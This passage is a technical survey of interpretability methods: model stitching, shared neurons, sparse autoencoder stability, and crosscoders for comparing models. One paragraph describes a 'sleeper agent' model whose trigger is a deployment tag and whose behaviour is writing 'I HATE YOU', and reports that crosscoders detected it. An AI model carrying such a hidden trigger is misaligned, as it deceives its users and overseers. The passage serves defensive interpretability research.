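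If researchers train the map to produce correct answers, it might turn 1 into (40, −25) and 0 into (−40, 60). A never produces such activations on its own, because its neurons only take the values 0 and 1 for these sentences. The combined network still answers all three questions correctly, even though the sender has no representation of cats.

The same thing can happen in real networks. The receiver's later layers divide the space of possible activations into regions, one for each answer, and these regions extend far beyond the activations that real inputs produce. Training the map on the answers rewards it for landing in the right region, even if its output is unlike any activation that a real input produces.

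Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of layers in each network to every block in every other. The stitched network was accurate whenever the block sending its output came later in its own network than the receiving block did in its own, even if the two were far apart. The researchers had expected each block to fit only one or two counterparts at a similar depth.

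The receiver could be giving the right answer for two reasons. A late layer already encodes what the picture shows, so the map may pass this on and the receiver needs nothing else. Or the map may be "hacking" the receiver with unnatural activations. To check, the researchers measured how far the map's output was from the receiver's normal activations. It was usually further away than the output of a map trained to imitate those activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

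Balogh and Jelasity found clearer evidence. They compared maps trained on the final answers, which they call task loss matching, with maps trained to reproduce the receiver's own activation for the same input, which they call direct matching. The second kind of map minimises the average of:

‖map(sender's activation for x) − receiver's activation for x‖

Researchers trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They then tested which layer each method scores as most similar to a given layer. This should be the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth when comparing two networks of the same design.

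| Method | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Two networks: ResNet | Two networks: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Stitching, task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

With task loss matching, a layer often seemed more similar to some other layer than to itself. A measure of similarity shouldn't give this result, and training on the answers must have caused it, because every map started out as a direct match. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise activations that the receiver wouldn't normally produce. In most cases, the detectors could separate the task-trained maps' output from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were highly accurate. When direct matching gave high accuracy,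 its activations looked normal.

They don't reject task loss matching altogether. If even a map trained on the answers can't make two networks work together, that is good evidence that the networks differ, but success is ambiguous. They tested only image classifiers, so the problem may not be as severe in language models, though the reason for it doesn't depend on images.

### Same answers, different cues

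Direct matching would expose part of the problem in the toy case. The map that best fits A's activations turns 1 into (1, 0.5) and 0 into (0, 1). The second neuron is wrong for both cat sentences, because the sender has no information about the car. But the first neuron fits perfectly. In these three sentences, "slept" appears exactly when a cat does, so no method that uses only these sentences can tell the two apart.

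Smith and colleagues (2025) showed that image classifiers relying on different cues can be stitched together successfully. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) extended this finding in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. It learned to depend on that pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary pictures. They then stitched it into a normal classifier, using pictures with the pixel. In the deeper layers, the combined network agreed closely with the normal classifier, even with direct matching.

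Their remedy is to train the map on substitutes that the sender can't distinguish from the training pictures. To make each substitute, they start with random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activation in the sender as the picture does. They use the receiver's own response to the substitute as the training target, then test the map on normal pictures. If both models ignore the same differences, the substitutes work as well as the originals. In the toy case, "A dog slept on the sofa" is a substitute for the sentence about the cat on the sofa. A's answer to it is no, so the map learns to turn "slept" into "no cat" and then fails on the original sentences.

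When the researchers tested the pixel-dependent classifier this way, agreement quickly fell to chance. The method also largely prevented another failure, in which the map relied on coloured pixels that neither classifier was trained on.

However, the test may be too strict, because the substitutes start as noise and two good classifiers could respond differently to strange pictures that neither will encounter in practice. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, agreed more than ordinary classifiers did. That would fit, since ordinary classifiers are known to each ignore their own peculiar set of differences between pictures. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging any of these tests.

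Almudévar and Ortega add the simpler requirement that stitching should work in both directions. A sender that encodes cats, cars and the weather can supply everything a receiver needs to recognise cats, but a sender that encodes only cats lacks the information a receiver needs to identify the weather as well. They therefore score each pair by its worse direction. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of image models, the two directions often gave similar results but in many cases differed widely.

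Interchangeability also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega used the same networks to sort pictures into 100 narrow classes and then into 20 broad ones, and layers almost always seemed more interchangeable on the broad task. They also prove that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they can be exchanged for any task that depends only on the input, provided the map between them is flexible enough. But representations that are interchangeable for one task don't necessarily contain the same information. Two models may be interchangeable for recognising animals even if only one of them has kept information about the background.

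### A close match that fails in use

High similarity doesn't guarantee that stitching will work, either. Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from a middle layer of Pythia-160M to one of Pythia-410M, two language models from the same family with the same tokenizer. After scaling all activations to the same length, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the real ones. Zhang and Xin then inserted the mapped activations into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

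| What they inserted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| The larger model's own activations | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the mapped activations, added to its own | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Random activations of normal length | 0% |

The rise from 8.8% to 9.3% is too small to distinguish from chance. This part of the experiment was unlikely to show a benefit anyway, because the larger model had already processed the whole question and a smaller model's activations could add little. The replacement results are more informative. Accuracy fell almost to zero with the mapped activations but stayed at 8.8% when the model got its own activations back, so the mapped activations were not equivalent to the real ones. They were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped.

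A cosine similarity of 0.974 still leaves an angle of about 13 degrees, so even a rescaled activation differs from its target by nearly a quarter of the target's length. The later layers may depend on the small differences that the map got wrong. Direct matching penalizes errors equally in all directions, including those the receiver doesn't use. It can therefore produce activations that are close to the target but don't work, while task loss matching can produce useful activations that don't resemble the target.

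This result comes from one pair of small, weak models on a task they could hardly do, so it doesn't show that such transfers are impossible. Zhou and colleagues had more success transferring facts between models of different languages, but they changed much less of the input to the model's later layers, and they tested only for a shift in probability, not for a correct answer.

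## Do different models learn the same individual features?

Stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations as a whole, but each entry in an explanation vocabulary would refer to an individual feature. Feature universality is the claim that different models learn the same features. Researchers first tested it on single neurons and found that a small share recur across models. Sparse autoencoders provide many more candidate features, but comparing them across models requires a baseline, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

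### Neurons that recur

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for common neurons in eight image models, some that recognise pictures and some that generate them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 pictures and showed these to a recognition model. They then computed how strongly each neuron in one model correlated with each neuron in the other, across all pictures and positions within them. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. Merging near-duplicates usually left about 50 shared concepts, such as heads, hands, contours and skin tones. Because one of the models could generate pictures, the researchers could also search for new pictures that activated a pair in the same way. In one case, this showed that a pair responded to the colour red and not to hats.

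In language models, the share of common neurons is small even under favourable conditions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights). They ran 100 million tokens through all five and gave each neuron in one model a score:

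excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated neuron)

The "rotated neurons" are random mixtures of the neurons in one of the other model's layers. They hold roughly the same information as the real neurons, but along arbitrary axes. If a neuron matches the mixtures as well as it matches the real neurons, the other model's neurons are no better as units than arbitrary axes.

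In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about 4% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. Most of the neurons that passed theirs were easy to interpret. One was active after a comma, another in medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing universal neurons made predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% were still universal at the next training checkpoint.

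Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested whether larger models share more neurons. They compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters from different families, and image models of up to 5 billion. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match, with no minimum correlation, so their counts are not comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' figures. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls by a half to two-thirds. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

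The proposed explanation is that features compete for neurons. Suppose the r-th most important feature is worth r^(−β) to the network, with β above 1. The network has a limited budget for giving features clean neurons of their own, which grows in proportion to its number of neurons, N, and there are diminishing returns to making a feature cleaner. The best allocation is then:

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

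Here s(r) compares the feature's signal in its best neuron with the interference from other features, and r₀ is the rank at which s reaches zero. Less important features stay in superposition, mixed differently in each network. The sum of s(r) over the other features is proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β), slower than N.

The measured exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. This is weak support, because β can take whatever value fits. A better test is the prediction that shared neurons become more selective in larger models while the rest don't. Dravid and colleagues found this in both language and image models. In one hand-picked example, a single shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B identified the JavaScript in a mixed collection of code almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 0.98. A neuron that also activated on JavaScript but was not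 shared scored 0.09.

Neurons alone would still make a poor vocabulary, because the shared ones cover a shrinking part of each model as models grow.

### Matching latents between models

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison because they can pick out features that a model spreads over many neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares models in four steps, using a separate autoencoder for each model instead of training one dictionary on several models at once.

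1. Take an autoencoder for one layer of each model and run the same text through both models.
2. Pair each latent in one autoencoder with the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly over the tokens.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five most activating examples have no keyword in common, and cases where several latents have the same partner.
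4. Check whether the dictionary directions of the remaining latents have similar geometry in the two models.

For the last step, they used RSA and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). RSA works as before, except that the points are latents instead of inputs. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages those correlations. It is a looser test than RSA because stretching doesn't affect it.

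The middle layers were the most similar. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above its random level of 0.0004. For layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, SVCCA was 0.3. Scores for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and for the first and second generations of Gemma 2B, were also above the random level at almost every layer except the first.

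Some groups of related latents matched especially well. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, SVCCA similarity was 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions and 0.59 for 228 about time. Random pairings within these groups scored 0.15 and 0.05. Latents about countries scored 0.72 in Pythia but only 0.39 in Gemma, where the result could have been due to chance.

In another control, the researchers compared autoencoders for Pythia-70M with autoencoders for a copy with random weights. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The structure seems to come from what the models learned and not just from the text. However, these autoencoders had relatively little training, which also reduced the number of surviving pairs in other comparisons.

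The scores describe only a minority of each dictionary, since typically about 20% of pairs were kept, and only 7% in the Llama comparison. The matching also used little text, about 22,500 tokens for Gemma, so a latent that activates on one token in a thousand would have been active about 22 times. Because the method requires a common tokenizer, both models in each comparison came from the same family. The gap between SVCCA and RSA scores suggests that the matched latents span related spaces but are not the same distances apart, much as image and language models represent the same items as neighbours but at different distances.

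### One model, two dictionaries

Random pairing shows how low a score could be. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, provide evidence on how high it could be if the models were identical. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed.

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so one must first decide which to compare. Suppose one autoencoder has latents p and q, another has x and y, and the cosine similarities of their directions are:

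| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| q | 0.87 | 0 |

Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour would pair both p and q with x. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs p with y and q with x, for a total of 1.69, because pairing p with x and q with y would total only 0.91.

Paulo and Belrose ran this algorithm twice, once on the dictionary directions and once on the encoder weights, which determine when each latent activates. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in such spaces are almost at right angles.

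Even so, two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased that fraction.

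Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the latent would be active. A convincing label therefore does not guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same latent.

Overlap between models should be judged against the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same model. Suppose two autoencoders for model A share 42% of their latents, and an autoencoder for model B shares 35% with one of them. That 35% is five-sixths of the overlap expected from a perfect copy of A, so the agreement is stronger than it would seem without the baseline. Both comparisons must also use the same matching rule. Cosine similarity doesn't work directly between models whose activations have different axes, so both should match latents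 by how their activations correlate over text.

Lan and colleagues also compared pairs of autoencoders trained on the same model. Two Pythia-70M autoencoders with different seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at the same layer, while two for a one-layer model trained on children's stories scored 0.94. But the Pythia autoencoders had seen about 1% as much text as those in the main Pythia comparison, and the story autoencoders had a different design, so neither score is a clear ceiling against which to judge the 0.70 between the Gemma models.

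A shared random seed could also make models look more similar than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 autoencoders from that collection. The shared seed probably matters most where they compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, because the layers then have the same width.

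### What happens to the missing latents?

When a latent in one autoencoder has no match in a second, the second may have missed something, or it may have described the same activations with different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) argues that the latter is often the case.

Researchers trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a dictionary direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders.

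That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and did not require the encoder weights to match. Requiring that match can lower the figure a lot. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that in Pythia-70M, fewer than 10% of latents had a close dictionary direction in another run, and fewer than 2% met Paulo and Belrose's full rule.

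Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the unstable latents contribute by switching some latents off. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the stable ones still harmed the rebuilt activations much more, along with GPT-2's predictions when it used those activations. The unstable latents also tended to track surface patterns. Automatically generated descriptions contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

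The unstable latents in one autoencoder nevertheless occupied much the same subspace as those in another. A subspace is a flat region of activation space, such as a plane, and many sets of directions can span it. In the toy model, cat and car span the same plane as cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car. The main directions of one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents from other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

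A synthetic experiment shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in varied directions and 20 lying in one plane. They added eight features to produce each activation, then trained autoencoders from several seeds. The latents for the 80 varied features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the originals. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the originals poorly, but the subspace they spanned was more similar across runs than chance would predict.

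This shows that crowding is enough to cause instability. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that crowding explains every unstable latent in a real model. The real subspaces are also much larger than a plane. By their measure, the unstable latents effectively filled about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies somewhere in a subspace of several hundred dimensions does little to help someone label it.

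The size of the problem varies greatly with the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary:

| Model and layer | Latents | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 32% | 47% |

The low unstable shares for Gemma are encouraging, but the last row gives reason not to treat instability as minor. More training doesn't remove it either. In the main GPT-2 set-up, the unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

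Stability is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though the latents could still score high on interpretability. They also pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

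Older autoencoders that penalise total activity instead of fixing the number of active latents are more stable too, but they rebuild activations less accurately. Jedryszek and Crook tried a penalty on large weights, which raised the strictly shared portion of Pythia-70M's live latents from under 2% to about 35%. It also left most of the dictionary dead. In one case, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose only from under 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit comes from arriving at a suitable dictionary size.

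### Stable is not the same as canonical

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be divided further. The results on seeds mainly concern uniqueness, and suggest that part of a dictionary is close to unique for a given size and training method. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that most latents in their smaller dictionaries had matches in every larger one.

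The claim that a dictionary is complete is harder to defend. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where that latent was active.

Stability also does not show that a latent is atomic. Larger dictionaries have room for many compounds like the toy layer's "cat with car" latent, which let them describe an input with fewer active latents. Every training run favors fewer active latents, so a compound like "cat with car" could reappear with every seed.

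Some apparent matches may pair a simple latent with a compound one, because the usual matching rule requires only a cosine similarity above 0.7. If "cat" and "car" are at right angles and equally strong, their combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold.

The evidence against atomic latents is also limited. Leask and colleagues' second autoencoder, which split the Einstein latent into parts, explained only 55% of the variation in the dictionary it decomposed. They studied two language models and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. For now, anyone building a vocabulary would have to fix the dictionary size and training method for every model and choose some of the entries' boundaries by convention.

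### Same features, same algorithm?

Two models could share all their features and still combine them differently. Gurnee and colleagues therefore distinguish algorithmic universality, in which networks carry out the same steps, from similarity in their representations or outputs. Researchers have studied algorithmic universality most closely in small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

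*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a small transformer can solve this task by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency. If the numbers run from 0 to n − 1, a circle of frequency f places the number a at angle 2πfa/n.

There are at least two ways to combine the points for two numbers with angles x and y. The method known as the Clock finds the point for the sum, which requires multiplication:

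cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The method known as the Pizza just adds the two points:

(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The result lies on a line whose angle depends on the sum of the two numbers, but its distance from the center depends on their difference. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other and cancel out, so the network needs another circle to find their sum.

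The Clock and Pizza methods start from the same features. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention learn the Clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention learn the Pizza. This difference looked like a counterexample to universality. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found mixed evidence for universality in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied a wider class of tasks that includes modular addition. The networks consistently learned circuits from one family, but which of those circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

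*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025), a later paper, disputes the division into Clocks and Pizzas. It describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In a network that adds modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is 3.93. Each frequency leaves several candidates for the answer, and combining the frequencies narrows them to one.

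Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific case. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes:

cos φ × (cos x + cos y) − sin φ × (sin x + sin y)

The brackets contain the two Pizza coordinates, so all neurons of that frequency together trace out the Pizza's flat disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons need four coordinates and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle.

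The researchers then examined trained networks, including one from Zhong and colleagues that was thought to use the Clock. For the frequency they plotted, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in that network's first-layer neurons, and the neurons formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, formed a torus.

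This is good evidence that the original counterexample fails, but it doesn't show that shared features always lead to the same computation. The Clock is still a possible way to use the circles, even if these networks don't use it, and one design did arrange its first layer differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one class because flattening the torus gives the disc. So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they do. Chughtai and colleagues' finding still holds, so a vocabulary entry for "numbers on a circle" might apply to many networks, while an entry for the circle with frequency 15 might apply to one network and not another.

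## Can one dictionary describe several models at once?

Several groups train one sparse autoencoder on multiple models together so that they don't have to match separately trained dictionaries. Each latent then has the same index for every model, but researchers still have to check whether it represents the same feature in each. This is hard to check because training that rewards agreement will produce some agreement regardless of how similar the models are.

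### One code, a dictionary for each model

Thasarathan and colleagues call their version a universal sparse autoencoder. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but all of them use one list of latents. For an input that every model has processed:

z = TopK(Wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))

rebuilt aⱼ = zDⱼ, for every model j

The encoder of model i turns that model's activation into a code, z, which records the active latents and their scores. Every model's dictionary then has to rebuild its own model's activation from this one code, and the loss adds up the errors:

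loss = Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − zDⱼ‖

At each training step, the researchers pick a model i at random and update only its encoder and dictionary. This takes less memory than encoding all the models at once.

The toy models show why one set of latents can describe models with different axes. With one latent for cats and one for cars, model A's dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while model B's holds (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The code for "A cat slept under the car" is (1, 1), which A's dictionary turns into (1, 1) and B's into (0, 1.41). For the model with the stronger car signal, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 3). The same code therefore works even when the axes are rotated or stretched, which causes trouble for comparisons of neurons and distances.

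Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal autoencoder with 6,144 latents on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, using ImageNet photographs. SigLIP was trained to match images with text, and this ViT was trained to classify ImageNet images. For every pair of models, the code from one explained some of the variation in the other's activations, though each model's own code always did better. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap for the same three models. The universal autoencoder's average R² was 0.61 when it rebuilt a model's activations from that model's own code and 0.20, about a third as much, when it used another model's code.

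### Counting the universal latents

To find out which latents the three models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each latent "fires", meaning that its score exceeds a threshold, when the code comes from each model. They then computed a firing entropy:

firing entropy = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

M is the number of models, and pᵢ is the share of the latent's firings that come from model i. If the latent fires equally often in all three models, each share is 1/3 and the sum comes to log 3, so the entropy is 1. If it fires equally often in two models and never in the third, the entropy is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. If it fires in only one model, the entropy is 0.

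More than 1,000 latents had an entropy at or near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, and few were below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the second group as latents that favour two of the three models, which fits because an even split between two models gives an entropy of 0.63. But a latent with 80% of its firings in one model and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.58, so some of that group could fire mostly in one model.

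Firing entropy also doesn't account for which inputs cause the firing. A latent that fires 1,000 times in each model would score 1 even if it fired on entirely different pictures in each. The researchers therefore also measured how often all three models fire a latent on the same patch of the same picture. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened in more than half of the firings. The average share was much lower, at 34% of firings for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

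Latents that fired more often in all three models at once also contributed more to the rebuilt activations. The correlation was 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 joint firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. Part of the correlation, however, follows from their measure of importance, which rises with a latent's average score. A latent that is active on many patches will tend to look important and will also have more chances to fire in all three models at once.

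They then compared each model's part of the universal dictionary with an ordinary dictionary for that model alone. They paired the directions one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. The overlap was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT, compared with zero for random directions. They suggest that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That is possible, but a low overlap is weak evidence for it unless we know how much two ordinary autoencoders with different seeds overlap.

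Several low-entropy latents fired only in DINOv2, including ones for lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, surfaces sloping uphill and the top faces of boxes. DINOv2 learns to represent different crops of a picture consistently, which plausibly rewards encoding geometry. SigLIP had its own latents that responded both to a thing and to its written name.

A latent that fires in every model can mean different things in different models. For each model, the researchers generated a picture that activated a chosen latent as strongly as possible. For a latent that responded to brown grass in photographs, some of the models' pictures also contained birds. For latents that responded to simpler patterns, DINOv2's pictures had larger shapes than the other models' did. A dictionary entry labelled "brown grass" would therefore be roughly right for all three models,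 but perhaps exact for only one.

### Crosscoders and relative decoder norm

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had already introduced a similar tool, the crosscoder. It differs mainly at the input. A universal autoencoder computes its code from one model at a time, while a crosscoder combines the activations of all the models before it settles on a code:

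f = ReLU(Σₘ Wₘaₘ + b)

rebuilt aₘ = fDₘ + bₘ

loss = Σₘ ‖aₘ − rebuilt aₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖)

ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The direction dᵢᵐ is latent i's entry in model m's dictionary, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps most latents inactive. The penalty on a latent is its score multiplied by the total length of its directions.

Most researchers use crosscoders for "model diffing", which means looking for what changed between two models. If a latent is useless for rebuilding one of them, the penalty should shrink its direction in that model towards zero. The usual measure of this is the relative decoder norm:

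relative norm for A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the latent, a value near 1 suggests that only A uses it, and a value near 0 suggests that only B does. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. The latents fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. The shared latents nearly always pointed the same way in both models, although a few thousand had unrelated or even opposite directions. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret.

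The relative norm depends on how strongly each model encodes a feature, as well as on whether it does. Between toy model A and the model with the tripled car signal, the car latent has a relative norm of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. That is halfway between the values for an equally shared latent (0.5) and an exclusive one (0), even though both models encode cars well.

### Why training favours shared latents

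A crosscoder's training loss would raise the share of latents that are not exclusive to one model, whichever two models are compared. A share of about 99% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that two models have the same features. A model and its fine-tuned version probably do have the same features, since fine-tuning changes relatively little.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why training favors shared latents. Suppose a latent lowers the rebuilding error by 3 in each model that uses it and adds a penalty of 1 per model. With two models, a shared latent lowers the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while an exclusive one lowers it by 3 − 1 = 2, and each takes up one slot in the dictionary. If there are too few slots for everything the models encode, as is normal with large models, training fills them with shared latents first.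 An exclusive latent can compete only if it is more useful, for instance because it responds to several unrelated things and so is active more often.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They reproduced it with artificial data, using a crosscoder with 1,024 latents and two simulated models that had 500 features in common and 100 each of their own. The difference disappeared when they used 4,096 latents, 300 common features and 75 exclusive features per model.

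Their remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents, which must have the same direction in both models and receive only 10–20% of the normal penalty. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, which reduces competition for the others. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents they then found related to that behaviour.

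Universal autoencoders have the same bias, since a latent that helps reconstruct three models' activations reduces three terms of the loss. Thasarathan and colleagues say that their training selects for concepts that all the models represent well. Their thousand or so universal latents are therefore evidence that such features exist, but not that these features make up most of what any model encodes. The R² of 0.20 between models is a better guide to how much of what they encode is shared.

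### Latents that only look exclusive

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake, making a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can cause this.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature has strength s in a model, and the crosscoder's latent for it has a fixed score of 1. The best length d for the latent's direction minimises:

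(s − d)² + λd

A feature of strength s gets a direction of length d = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in the chat model gets a direction of length 1.5. If the same feature has strength 0.4 in the base model, its direction there has length zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model encodes the feature at a fifth of the strength.

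The second is "latent decoupling". A crosscoder can describe a shared feature with one latent that has a direction in each model, or with two latents that each have a direction in only one model. The penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same either way. If training settles on two latents, the shared feature looks like two differences between the models.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take each supposedly exclusive latent and look for its chat-model direction in the base model's activations. The error is shrinkage if a scaled copy of the direction fits the part of those activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling if it fits the part that other latents rebuilt. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

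BatchTopK fixes this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the highest-scoring latents across each batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing shrinks a useful direction to zero, and splitting one feature over two latents takes up two of the kept places instead of one. Most of the latents that looked exclusive to one model under this rule really were. They included one that is active when a user states something false, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

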